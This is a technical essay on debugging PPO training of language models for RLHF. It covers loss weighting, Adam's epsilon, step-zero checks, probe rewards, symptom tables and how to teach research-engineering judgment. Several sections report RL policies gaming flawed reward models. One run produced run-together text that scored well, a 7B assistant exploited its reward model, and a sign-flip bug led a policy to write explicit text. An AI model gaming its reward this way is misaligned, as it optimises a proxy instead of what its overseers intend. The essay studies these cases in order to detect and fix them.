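Gradient accumulation also affects how much each token counts. Suppose a minibatch contains responses of 10, 10, 50 and 50 tokens, split into two microbatches of two responses each, and the loss is meant to be the mean over all 120 tokens. Many training loops compute the mean within each microbatch and then average the results, so the gradient depends on how the shuffle groups the responses. If the two short responses share a microbatch, each of their tokens gets a weight of 1/40, and each token of the long ones gets 1/200. If each short response is paired with a long one, every token gets 1/120.

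The fix is to count the response tokens in the whole minibatch, sum the losses in each microbatch, and divide each sum by that count. One way to test this is to compute the gradient of the same minibatch with microbatches of one, two and four responses. The three gradients should agree to rounding error. The test also catches code that whitens advantages separately in each microbatch.

Experiments suggest that the weighting can matter a good deal. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO and LoRA, and compared averaging over all tokens with averaging within each response and then across responses.

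| Model and learning rate | Mean over tokens | Mean within responses first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, 10⁻⁵ | 12.24% | 16.54% |
| 1.7B, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.50% | 15.85% |
| 4B, 10⁻⁵ | 21.07% | 20.21% |
| 4B, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 21.54% | 24.36% |

Weighting responses equally worked better in three of four cases, and on the 4B model the better choice depended on the learning rate. The tasks were long and multi-turn, so the result doesn't show which mean works better for short summaries.

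Advantage whitening should use the same weights as the loss. Suppose every token in a 50-token response has an advantage of +1 and every token in a 10-token response has −1. The mean is zero over responses but +0.67 over tokens, so if whitening is done over responses, a token-mean loss pushes up the probability of most of the tokens the policy wrote. *SPO++* (2026) tested this on a 0.8B model that plays a text-based household game. Normalizing over tokens instead of whole trajectories raised its combined learning measure by 10.7 ± 4.0 percentage points, with three seeds but only ten training steps.

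### Where Adam adds epsilon

PPO's clipping can't limit the first step of an iteration, because every ratio is still 1. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues infer in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) that how far the policy moves depends heavily on the optimizer, which is nearly always Adam.

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. Both start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ at step t and corrects m in a similar way. It then moves the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. A small constant ε in the denominator prevents division by zero and shrinks the steps for weights with tiny gradients.

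PyTorch adds ε after correcting v, and TensorFlow adds it before. Written in the same form, the denominators are

PyTorch: √v + ε √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

TensorFlow: √v + ε

With ε set to 10⁻⁵, PyTorch's term at step 1 is 10⁻⁵ × √0.001, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. It reaches 31% of ε after 100 steps and 80% after 1,000. The table shows how far the first step moves a weight, as a fraction of the learning rate.

| Gradient | TensorFlow, ε = 10⁻⁵ | PyTorch, ε = 10⁻⁵ | PyTorch, ε = 10⁻⁸ (default) |
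|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.03 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.003 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues saved the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's 2019 TensorFlow code. They trained on the same data with PyTorch's Adam and with a version of Adam that they wrote in PyTorch using TensorFlow's formula. These are the results after two epochs, the post's term for passes over a batch:

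| | OpenAI's code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow formula in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
| Clipped fraction | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The last column makes the experiment convincing because changing only the formula removes nearly all of the difference. The sample was probably small, since the unrounded clipped fractions equal 7, 31 and 8 divided by 1,536, the number of tokens in 64 responses of 24 tokens. For comparison with other runs, the table's approximate KL matches half the mean squared log difference (k2), while ICLR Blog Track gives the plain average of the log difference (k1) for OpenAI's older PPO code.

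In full training runs, the two optimizers performed about equally well on the smallest GPT-2. On GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, PyTorch's Adam caused larger spikes in the score and in the KL from the reference policy. The KL reached 17.5 in one seed, against a target of 6. This may be because a larger network spreads the gradient over more weights, so more of them have gradients small enough for ε to matter, but the post doesn't test this explanation.

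The experiment shows that the same ε produces larger early updates in PyTorch, which matters to anyone trying to match OpenAI's learning curves. It doesn't show that PyTorch's Adam trains a worse model. The 2024 recipe used AdamW, which places ε the same way in PyTorch, and Huang and colleagues trained 2.8B and 6.9B models successfully with it. Their failures were at 1B, where KL drifted to about 50 in one run and 85 in another. Nobody repeated those runs with the other placement of ε, so we don't know whether the optimizer contributed to the failures.

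A student who sees KL spikes in the first hundred steps can test this cheaply by setting PyTorch's ε before each step to

10⁻⁵ / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

which makes its update identical to TensorFlow's. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first steps should help for the same reason. The value 10⁻⁵ itself comes from OpenAI's original PPO code, and the PPO paper doesn't mention it. According to ICLR Blog Track, Engstrom and colleagues used 10⁻⁸, and a large later search recommended 10⁻⁷.

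### Older evidence on code-level choices

Engstrom and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO and with its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence of each update directly. They ran each algorithm with and without the extras in OpenAI's PPO code, such as reward scaling, special weight initialization and a falling learning rate. The table gives the average reward on three tasks.

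| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| PPO with extras, no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
| TRPO with extras | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without extras | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

The extras mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Even without clipping, PPO with the extras beat PPO without them, although the unclipped version benefited from a search over which extras to use. Clipping also did not keep the ratios within the clipping range, even in well-tuned runs, so a largest ratio of 1.81 does not by itself indicate a bug. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) also found that the extras improve PPO, but that TRPO was consistently better than PPO with or without them.

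In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained 250,000 agents on five control tasks, varying more than 50 such choices. A clipping range of 0.2 or 0.3 worked reasonably well on all five tasks, gradient clipping helped slightly, and value clipping hurt. Many of their other findings don't apply to RLHF. For example, shrinking the weights of the policy's last layer at initialization raised performance on Humanoid by 66%, but a language model's last layer is already trained.

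Their warning that some choices interact carries over better. The learning rate and the minibatch size interact, for example, so changing one while holding the other fixed can give misleading results. The same concern applies to the Adam comparison, which changed the treatment of ε without retuning the learning rate. A lower rate might have removed the spikes. For language models, *Delve into PPO* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) names constraints on how far the policy can move as the key factor in stable training. The batching and optimizer errors above disturb these constraints.

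### The published settings on one GPU

The 2024 recipe uses AdamW with ε = 10⁻⁵ and a learning rate that falls linearly from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to zero. Each batch of 512 responses forms one minibatch, and the code makes four passes over it with a clipping range of 0.2. Huang and colleagues did not search for a better learning rate, so theirs is a safe starting point but may not be the best value.

The simplest way to fit this on one GPU is to keep the batch at 512 and make the microbatches as small as memory requires. Training takes longer, but if the loss is averaged correctly, the updates are the same up to rounding error.

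If 512 responses take too long to generate, the batch has to shrink, and the learning rate should shrink with it. A batch of 64 has gradients about 2.8 times as noisy and takes eight times as many steps over the same number of responses. A common rule of thumb for Adam scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ for a batch of 64. None of these studies tests that rule on RLHF, so a short comparison of two or three rates is worthwhile.

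LoRA saves more memory, because the frozen weights need no optimizer state. *BoostAPR* (2026), which trains a model to repair programs, ran PPO for 300 steps with LoRA matrices of rank 64, a batch size of 64, four rollouts per problem and the usual clipping range of 0.2. LoRA generally needs a higher learning rate than full training, so copying 3 × 10⁻⁶ into a LoRA run may barely change the policy. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* used 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵.

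A shorter run also needs a shorter learning-rate schedule. For 100,000 responses in batches of 512, the learning rate should reach zero after about 780 optimizer steps instead of 7,800. If the code advances the schedule once per microbatch, with 64 microbatches to a batch, the learning rate in the full-length run reaches zero at about iteration 30 of 1,950, and every training curve is flat after that.

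## Finding the fault in a failed run

A student with a failed run usually doesn't know which step caused the failure. Bouchoucha, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024) point out that faults in deep reinforcement learning often cause odd behavior without an error message. A rising score doesn't rule out a fault either, because a model trained with buggy code can still learn something, according to *Debugging RL, Without the Agonising Pain*, a reader's 2025 notes on Andy Jones's guide of the same name.

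The procedure here goes from cheap tests to expensive ones. The first ones take minutes, and full training runs come last.

### Read the responses

The first step is to print about twenty responses each from the start, middle and end of the run, with special tokens visible and the raw score, KL and length next to each. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends looking at what the agent does because learning curves can hide a bug or an exploit. Sorting the responses by score also helps, because the highest-scoring ones show what the reward model favors and the lowest-scoring ones often reveal scoring errors, such as a good summary with a score of exactly −1.

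Different faults produce different kinds of bad text. Without a KL penalty, Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment model produced continuations like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Unrelated text after a finished summary means the code keeps tokens sampled past EOS. Fluent summaries of the wrong post suggest the code has mixed up rows.

In a 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues colored each token by its rank among the pretrained model's predictions. In their 1B samples, most tokens were the pretrained model's first choice, and the changes were mainly at the beginning and end of the summary. The same display can help with debugging. If most tokens rank low in the first iteration, the code is probably reading the predictions at the wrong position. If ranks start high and fall later, the policy has drifted.

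### Check what must hold at step zero

Several quantities have known values in the first iteration, when the policy and the reference policy are still identical.

| Quantity | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Position where the code reads the score | An EOS token inside the response |
| KL per response | 0 |
| Probability ratios before the first gradient step | 1 |
| Sum of a response's rewards before whitening | Its score |
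| Log probabilities from the training pass | Equal to the sampler's own, apart from rounding |
| Optimizer steps per iteration | 4 with the 2024 recipe |
| Reward model's score for a fixed text, before and after the iteration | Unchanged |

Code that confuses the reference policy with the rollout policy passes the checks at step zero, so they are worth running again at iteration 50. By then the KL is above zero, and the rewards should add up to the score minus β times the summed log-probability difference.

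The notes on Jones's guide recommend tests that finish in seconds and don't depend on a random seed. The ratio test qualifies because it holds for any seed, whereas a test that requires the score to reach 2 after ten iterations can fail by chance.

### Train on a reward with a known answer

Next, the student replaces the reward model with a few lines of code for which the highest-scoring response is obvious. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning* describes "probe environments", small problems that help locate an error and confirm that an algorithm learns. PyTorch's checklist likewise suggests toy problems with known optimal returns. These three rewards serve the same purpose for a language model that writes up to 24 tokens, with β set to zero.

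| Reward | Best possible value | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Number of " the" tokens | 24 | Wrong sign, or an optimizer attached to the wrong weights |
| Number of times " the" directly follows " of" | 12 | Missing one-position shift |
| 1 if the response ends within ten tokens, otherwise 0 | 1 | EOS left out of the response mask |

Counting " the" is too lenient a test on its own. Code that omits the one-position shift trains the policy to repeat tokens, so the count still rises. Repetition doesn't raise the second reward, which requires two tokens to alternate. A policy that mixed them at random would average about 5.75.

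A one-token version also tests the KL penalty. Suppose the reward is 1 for a set of tokens that the reference policy picks 5% of the time after a fixed prompt, and 0 for all others. The best policy gives each token a probability proportional to π_ref × e^(reward/β), so with β at 0.5 it picks from the set with probability

0.05 e² / (0.05 e² + 0.95) = 0.28

If training settles at 74% instead, the effective β is 0.25, and if it settles at 13%, the effective β is 1. In a correct run, the KL should end at 0.283, and each token's reward after the penalty should be 0.139, which the value head should also predict. Sampling must use temperature 1, and advantage whitening must be off because every token has the same penalized reward at the optimum, so whitening would only magnify noise.

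Ziegler and colleagues ran a larger version of this test with a 124M model. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward, and they estimated the best achievable reward by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and weighting each by e^(reward/β). After 2 million continuations the policy was still well short of the optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap. So a short run that moves in the right direction but stops early is not evidence of a bug. The estimate also needs more samples as the policy drifts, roughly e^KL per prompt at least, which is about 400 at a KL of 6 and 3,000 at a KL of 8.

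### Set beta to zero, then very high

The next step is two short runs with the real reward model and any adaptive controller turned off. With β at zero, the score should rise faster than usual and the text should eventually deteriorate. With β at a hundred times its normal value, the responses should look like the fine-tuned model's and the KL should stay close to zero. It won't be exactly zero, because whitening the advantages turns even a tiny penalty into full-size updates.

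If the score stays flat with β at zero, the penalty isn't the cause. If the policy learned the hand-written rewards but can't raise the real score, the fault is probably in the scoring code. If the KL keeps growing at the high β, the penalty has the wrong sign or doesn't reach the policy. If both runs go as expected, the remaining possible causes are the value of β, the reward model and the hyperparameters.

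### Compare with a reference on recorded inputs

A reference implementation is most useful when it processes the same data as the program being tested. When Huang and colleagues compared optimizers in their 2023 post, they ran their own program on data saved from OpenAI's, so any difference had to come from the calculations rather than sampling.

A student can record one batch from Hugging Face's PPO trainer, load the same weights into that trainer and their own program, and compare the intermediate results in the order the code computes them: masks, log probabilities, values, rewards, advantages, losses, gradients, and the ratios after one step. The fault is in the step that produces the first mismatch. Ziegler and colleagues similarly isolated one part of their system. Running human labeling, reward-model training and PPO together made debugging hard, so they often had to switch to training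 the reward model alone to find a problem.

A reference implementation can also have bugs, and a program that matches it exactly will reproduce them. For example, Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's 2019 code mistakenly shuffles the dataset with the same seed in all eight of its processes, although it gives each process its own seed for sampling.

### Tune last, and with several seeds

Tuning comes last because a new learning rate can hide a bug without removing it. It also takes the most compute, because each change has to be tested over several runs. In the 2024 paper, two of the four 1B runs failed even though all four used identical settings. If half of all runs fail by chance, a useless change will appear to work half the time when the student tests it once, but all four runs will succeed only about 6% of the time when the student tests it four times. Ziegler and colleagues attributed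 the poor performance of one of their style policies, trained on 2,500 comparisons, to randomness in the training.

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz writes that long waits between attempts require a different mindset from ordinary programming, and that one should expect to be stuck for several weeks at a time. He advises investigating whenever something is confusing. It is worth spending an hour on a number that is slightly off in a quick test when the alternative is another three-day run.

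### From symptom to cause

The table lists seven common symptoms and, for each, a test that separates the likely causes.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL below zero for several iterations | Top-k, top-p, greedy generation, a minimum length or a repetition penalty; log difference taken in the wrong order | Turn off every restriction on sampling. If the KL stays negative, compare the log differences with the three-token example. |
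| KL jumps in the first updates | Dropout; wrong reference model; an optimizer step after every microbatch; large early Adam steps | Measure the KL before the first step. If it isn't zero, the models or passes differ. If it is zero, count the optimizer steps, then try a learning-rate warmup. |
| Responses never end | EOS used as padding in fine-tuning; EOS banned by the generation settings; unfinished responses scoring higher than finished ones | Generate from the fine-tuned model before PPO. If it stops normally, compare the average scores of finished and unfinished responses. |
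| One-token responses | Reward model that likes empty answers; whitening or a nonnegative KL estimate that charges for every token; biased values | Score a one-token response by hand. If the score is low, add up its rewards after the penalty and whitening. If the total is low too, inspect the advantage at EOS. |
| Flat score | Logging after normalization; effective β too high; learning rate already at zero; score read at the wrong token | Log raw scores and their standard deviation, check that the ratios change after a step, then run with β at zero. |
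| Rising score, worsening text | Flawed reward model; penalty inactive or with the wrong sign; β too low | Run with a very high β. If the KL stays low, the penalty works, which leaves the reward model and the choice of β. |
| Value loss doesn't fall | Targets computed from whitened advantages; value clipping with uncentered scores; learning rate too low | Train only the value function on one saved batch, without clipping. If the loss falls there, look at clipping and the learning rate. If not, check the targets and the one-position shift. |

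In the 2023 post, Huang and colleagues also suggest that overly large early updates might lead to negative KL, because the penalty becomes so large that training may mostly reduce the penalty and overshoot. They don't test this guess.

### A constructed example, from log to fix

This case is constructed, with invented numbers. A student trains a 1B Pythia summarizer with batches of 512 responses, and the score doesn't move.

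| Iteration | 1 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −5.31 | −5.31 | −5.31 |
| KL per response | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Responses with EOS | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average length in tokens | 31 | 30 | 31 |

A learning rate that is too low would not explain a score this flat. The 1B reward model's scores have a standard deviation of about 1.7, so an average over 512 responses should move by about 0.07 between iterations even if the policy learns nothing.

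The student prints twenty responses. They are ordinary summaries, but three break off at 53 tokens without an EOS token, although the log records one for every response. The step-zero checks pass. The KL is 0, the ratios are 1, and the code reads every response's score at an EOS token. A policy trained on the " of the" reward learns to alternate the two tokens, which rules out the update as the source of the fault. With β set to zero and the real reward model, the score is still −5.31.

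Scoring is the remaining possible cause, so the student scores three responses to one Reddit post, using its reference summary, a summary of a different post and a string of random tokens. All three get −5.31. The student then prints the index where the code reads the score, as well as the token. The index is 0 every time, but for a 31-token response it should be 542.

The code had replaced the padding IDs with 0, the ID of Pythia's EOS token, so a search for the first EOS in the whole row stopped at the padding in front of the prompt. A causal model's output at that position can't depend on later tokens, so every response got the same score. The KL rose at first because the value head hadn't yet learned this constant, then fell because only the KL penalty was left to optimize.

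The fix is to search only the response, using the original token IDs. In the next run, the first average score is −0.3, 86% of responses have an EOS token, and the score begins to rise. The student also changes the step-zero check to test the index as well as the token.

### A flipped sign that produced fluent text

Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug that reversed the sign of the reward after they reorganized their code. Reversing the whole reward would normally turn the KL penalty into a bonus for drifting from the reference model and produce gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the two reversals apparently canceled out for that term, and the policy stayed close to natural language while it minimized the reward model's score.

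The instructions told human labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The policy quickly learned to write only such text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished. They suggest letting any labeler who sees such output halt the training, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the assembly line.

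A student has no labelers, but the program can do the same job. The raw score, logged before any code outside the reward model changes it, would have fallen from the start. A simple rule is to stop the run if the average raw score stays below its initial value for 20 iterations. The " the" test would also have caught the bug within minutes, since the count would have gone to zero.

### The 1B runs that scored well and wrote badly

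In the 2024 paper, GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries from the two failed 1B runs less than 20% of the time. Those runs reached KLs of about 50 and 85. With β at 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from their reward, yet their total reward was higher than that of the other two 1B runs. Even if every summary used all 53 tokens, a KL of 85 would average 1.6 per token, which makes a typical sampled token about five times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy.

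The failure is obvious in the samples, where one of the policies ran its words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Huang and colleagues don't explain why the reward model scored this highly. The reward model's training data probably contained no such text, because people had compared readable summaries, so its scores for such text could be anything. It was also weak on ordinary text, with accuracy ranging from 51% to 77% across the batches of human comparisons used for validation.

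A coding error is an unlikely explanation. The same program trained the larger models well, and Huang and colleagues point out that nothing went wrong in the optimization itself.

### Curves that look healthy, and better ones to watch

Zheng and colleagues had the same problem with their 7B assistant, whose losses converged smoothly even as it learned to exploit the reward model. They conclude that reward and loss curves don't show whether PPO is optimizing correctly, and they propose watching three other quantities:

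- the KL divergence from the reference policy
- the average response length
- the perplexity of the policy's own responses

Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log probability per token. A value of 3 means the policy is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. When one team's policy collapsed into a few high-scoring patterns, its responses became longer and their perplexity fell. PyTorch's checklist includes a related warning sign, policy entropy that converges too quickly or changes drastically.

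When summaries are limited to 53 tokens, length can't grow much, so KL and perplexity are probably more informative. Longer responses aren't always a bad sign. The PPO models in the 2024 paper wrote longer summaries than the fine-tuned ones, but they also won more often when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length. Responses can also improve without a high KL. Zheng and colleagues saw quality rise significantly at a KL of almost zero.

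These metrics reveal instability better than they measure quality, and Zheng and colleagues write that researchers still need a better indicator of performance during training. A practical student log would therefore include them with the raw score and its standard deviation, the share of responses with EOS, the clipped fraction, the explained variance and five complete responses. Every hundred iterations or so, the student can also have a stronger model compare a fixed set of summaries with the fine-tuned model's.

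### Telling a bug from a flawed reward

A run with high scores and bad text may have a bug, or it may have correctly optimized a reward that doesn't measure quality. Recomputing the objective outside the training program can show which. A short separate script can score a few hundred saved responses from both the final policy and the fine-tuned model, then subtract from each score β times the summed log-probability differences between the two models.

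If the bad responses have the higher total, PPO maximized the objective as written, and the reward model or β needs to change. The two 1B runs fit this description. If the bad responses have the lower total, the training program maximized something else, as in the sign-flip case. The separate script shouldn't share any scoring code with the training program, because an error in that code would affect both.

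A reward model can also be tested without PPO. The student samples 64 responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model and reads the one with the highest score. If these highest-scoring responses are often worse than a random sample, the reward model is at fault. Choosing the best of 64 corresponds to a KL of at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2, so this test can't reveal flaws that appear only at a KL of 50. Zheng and colleagues looked at the pairs on which their reward models disagreed most with people. The Chinese model favored much longer responses, some with invented facts, and the English one gave low scores to responses that admitted a lack of information. They also found that a reward model trained for 200 steps was about as accurate as one trained for a full pass over the data but gave poor results in PPO, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a reward model will work in PPO.

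Another check is to score the responses with a reward model trained from a different seed. If the score rises only on the model used in training, the policy is exploiting that model's quirks. The second model can still make the same errors as the first. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, the poster's mother wakes him with a loud TV, and he takes revenge by playing music that shakes the walls. In the 1B PPO model's summary, the mother makes the wall-shaking noise. The separate 6.9B reward model gave this summary 1.33, nearly the same score as the human summary.

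Both explanations can be true at once. If a bug keeps the KL penalty from reaching the policy, the policy can exploit a reward model that would have been good enough with the penalty working. The high-β run should therefore come before deciding whether to retrain the reward model. If the penalty works, the easiest remedies are a higher β and an earlier checkpoint, chosen by the judge's preferences instead of the score.

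The judge needs checking too. In the 2019 summarization experiments, human labelers preferred the policy's Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time. The policy mostly copied whole sentences from the post, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labelers checked for copying because it was a quick way to judge accuracy.

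## Whether this debugging builds research-engineering judgment

Research engineers, who build and run experiments, need judgment about which experiment to run next, whether to believe the result and when to give up on an idea. People often recommend reimplementing an algorithm to acquire this judgment, and they may be right. But a student who finds a missing mask by working through a checklist has only fixed one program, and the next one may fail in a way that no checklist covers.

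### Making judgment measurable

Research-engineering judgment needs a definition that a teacher could use to score students. Four abilities seem to cover most of it: predicting what a change will do, choosing the test that would answer a question with the least effort, noticing an implausible result, and knowing when to stop.

Predictions are the easiest to score. Before a run, the student assigns a probability to a specific claim, such as 80% that multiplying β by ten will at least halve the KL at iteration 50. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. At 80%, the student scores 0.04 if the claim comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always writes 50% scores 0.25.

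A student who gives 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has a long-run average Brier score of 0.16. But over 12 predictions that average has a standard error of 0.07, which is too large to reliably distinguish this student from one who always writes 50%. The score is therefore more useful for comparing groups than for grading individuals.

The choice of test has a simple theory behind it. Suppose a run's score is flat, and the student thinks the scoring code is at fault with a probability of 40%, an excessive KL penalty with 30%, the policy update with 20% and the learning rate with 10%. A test that clears or convicts one suspect with probability p yields

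−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. With invented times, three possible tests compare as follows.

| Test | Suspect | Time | Bits | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score three texts by hand | Scoring code | 5 minutes | 0.97 | 11.7 |
| Short run with β at zero | KL penalty | 2 hours | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Full run with a new learning rate | Learning rate | 10 hours | 0.47 | 0.05 |

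The probabilities hardly matter when the tests differ this much in how long they take. Even if the student gave the scoring code only a 5% chance of being at fault, the five-minute test would still yield 3.4 bits per hour and come first. Real tests are less conclusive, because if the score stays flat after a change of learning rate, the learning rate may still be at fault.

To measure whether students notice implausible results, a teacher can mix logs from faulty runs with logs from sound ones and ask which look wrong. Without the sound logs, a student who flagged everything would get a perfect score. Students should flag an average score that stays the same to two decimals for 200 iterations, but not negative log-probability differences on single tokens.

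Knowing when to stop is the hardest skill to score, because the right moment depends on what the student could have known. One workable measure is for the teacher to use runs whose code has no faults and record how long the student keeps searching the code after there is enough evidence to rule out a fault.

### What practitioners say they learned

In *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, Achiam (2018) makes the best-known case for writing algorithms from scratch, which he calls "by far the best way to develop an understanding of how they work". He argues that code can fail silently, and that sometimes the only way to find the bug is to read the code while knowing exactly what it should do. Writing the code forces a student to learn this. He also thinks the work helps with research, because reimplementing a method shows how it is brittle and could be improved.

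He recommends that students keep each debugging experiment under about five minutes, search hard for a bug before changing hyperparameters, and commit in advance to reporting whatever the final runs show. These habits match the definition above fairly well, and he expects them to stay useful after the learning stage.

Rahtz gives a more mixed report in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. He reimplemented a 2017 method from OpenAI and DeepMind that trains agents from human comparisons, a precursor to RLHF. Runs took up to ten hours, so his habit of trying the first idea that came to mind wasted days. He learned to spend half an hour or more thinking through possible explanations first, and to run only the experiment that would best distinguish between them. Before each run, he asked himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very",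 he imagined the failure, fixed whatever came to mind and asked again.

He also describes how noticing something odd helped him. Feeding the network the difference between video frames worked much better than feeding it the frames themselves. He could have just kept the improvement, but the environment was so simple that the size of the gain puzzled him. He worked out that taking the difference removed the background, which pointed to a fault in normalization. He had already lost a couple of months to normalization errors.

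His overall verdict supports only half of the claim. He felt that his engineering had improved a lot, including his ability to recognize common mistakes, but that his research ability, which he had set out to improve, had not improved much. He thinks finding interesting, tractable ideas is the harder part of research, and that he might have learned more by reading influential papers and writing critiques of them. To build both skills, he suggests extending a paper that comes with clean code. The four abilities don't include choosing what to study, so his experience isn't evidence that debugging fails to build them, but it limits what a teacher can promise.

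Both accounts are personal testimony, and neither man measured his skill before and after the debugging. People who gave up on a reproduction are also less likely to have written about it.

### What courses ask students to write

Course materials differ in how much work they leave to the student, and so do the individual problems in OpenAI's *Exercises*, which accompany Achiam's essay. The problems use simulated robots instead of language models, and TD3 and DDPG in the table are two algorithms for controlling the robots.

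| Exercise | Student's work | Supplied | How the student knows it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | One log-probability function | Everything else | Outputs match a correct version on random inputs |
| 1.2 | The policy network for PPO | The rest of the algorithm | Average score above 500 at the end of a run of 3 to 5 minutes |
| 1.3 | The losses for TD3 | Everything but the mathematics | Learning is visible within ten epochs |
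| 2.2 | A diagnosis of a silent bug in DDPG | A faulty and a correct program | A published solution |

A program passes Exercise 1.2 based on its score, which is weak evidence that the student understands the code. Achiam warns that code with a serious bug can still work in one environment and advises testing in several.

Exercise 2.2 is the closest precedent for training judgment directly. The student runs the faulty and correct programs with three random seeds each, at about ten minutes per run, and compares the learning curves. Without looking at the correct version of the faulty part, the student then has to explain what the bug is and how it breaks training. For a bonus question, the student predicts whether any choice of hyperparameters would have hidden the bug, which teaches why tuning should come last. The exercise still removes much of the difficulty, because the student knows that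 a bug exists and which part of the program contains it. OpenAI has also published *Solution to Exercise 2.2*, so the exercise is better for practice than for assessment.

The RLHF Book supplies the most code for language models. Lambert's slides for the fourth lecture give short working code for the log probabilities, GAE, both clipped losses and advantage whitening, but no exercises. They also list common silent bugs, such as including prompt tokens in the policy loss. The book's companion slides, *Q&A 1*, answer students' questions with more code. Someone who assembles a PPO loop from these pieces will avoid many errors and so have fewer to diagnose.

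Even with good reference material, readers have to make some decisions themselves. Lambert gives 5% to 30% as a healthy range for the clipped fraction, but labels his ranges illustrative. OpenAI's own code clipped about 0.5% of tokens in the optimizer comparison described earlier, so a student who applied the range strictly would try to fix working code. According to the slides, code can also leave the EOS token out of the loss as long as it does so consistently. Predicting how this would affect a summarizer would be a good test of understanding.

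*How ARENA course material gets made* describes how ARENA, a training program for technical AI safety work, developed its exercises on interpreting language models. The person writing the exercises picks something concrete, replicates a paper until they understand it, and then turns the replication into exercises. The writer therefore works through most of the open-ended confusion, and students probably face much less of it. This teaches a paper's ideas efficiently but gives students less practice in getting unstuck.

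Reports of graduates' success would be weak evidence that a course like ARENA works. ARENA received far more applications than it had places for, and people who get through that kind of selection would probably have done well anyway. A fairer comparison would be to admit applicants near the cutoff by lottery and follow both those admitted and those turned away.

### What controlled trials show about learning with AI

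The best evidence on whether people learn by resolving errors themselves comes from trials that let some participants use an AI assistant to resolve them instead. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for concurrent operations that none of them had used before. Both groups could search the web, but only one could use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI.

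The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower and was not significantly faster. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. (Shen and Tamkin call it 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is 15%. Anthropic's summary of the trial gives averages of 50% and 67% in its text and about 50% and 65% in a figure caption.)

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not registered this comparison in advance, so the result is tentative. They suggest that people without the assistant got more practice, since the median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the group that had the assistant. The trial did not vary the number of errors separately, so it can't confirm this.

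Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
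| Repeatedly had the assistant debug or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The participants who handed their debugging to the AI scored lowest and took longest. There were only four of them, and participants chose their own approach, so those who were already struggling may have asked for more help. The seven who asked only conceptual questions ran into many errors, resolved them on their own and scored about as well as the group without AI.

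Retyping the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the quiz score. If writing PPO "from scratch" has a benefit, it probably comes from deciding what the code should do and finding out why it doesn't do that. A student who copies a reference implementation line by line does little of either.

Fan (2026) reviews this trial with others in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* and finds results in both directions. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about a thousand high-school students a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics practice. Compared with students who never had the tutor, those who used an ordinary version scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Those who used a version that gave hints instead of solutions scored 127% higher in practice and did not do detectably worse on the exam.

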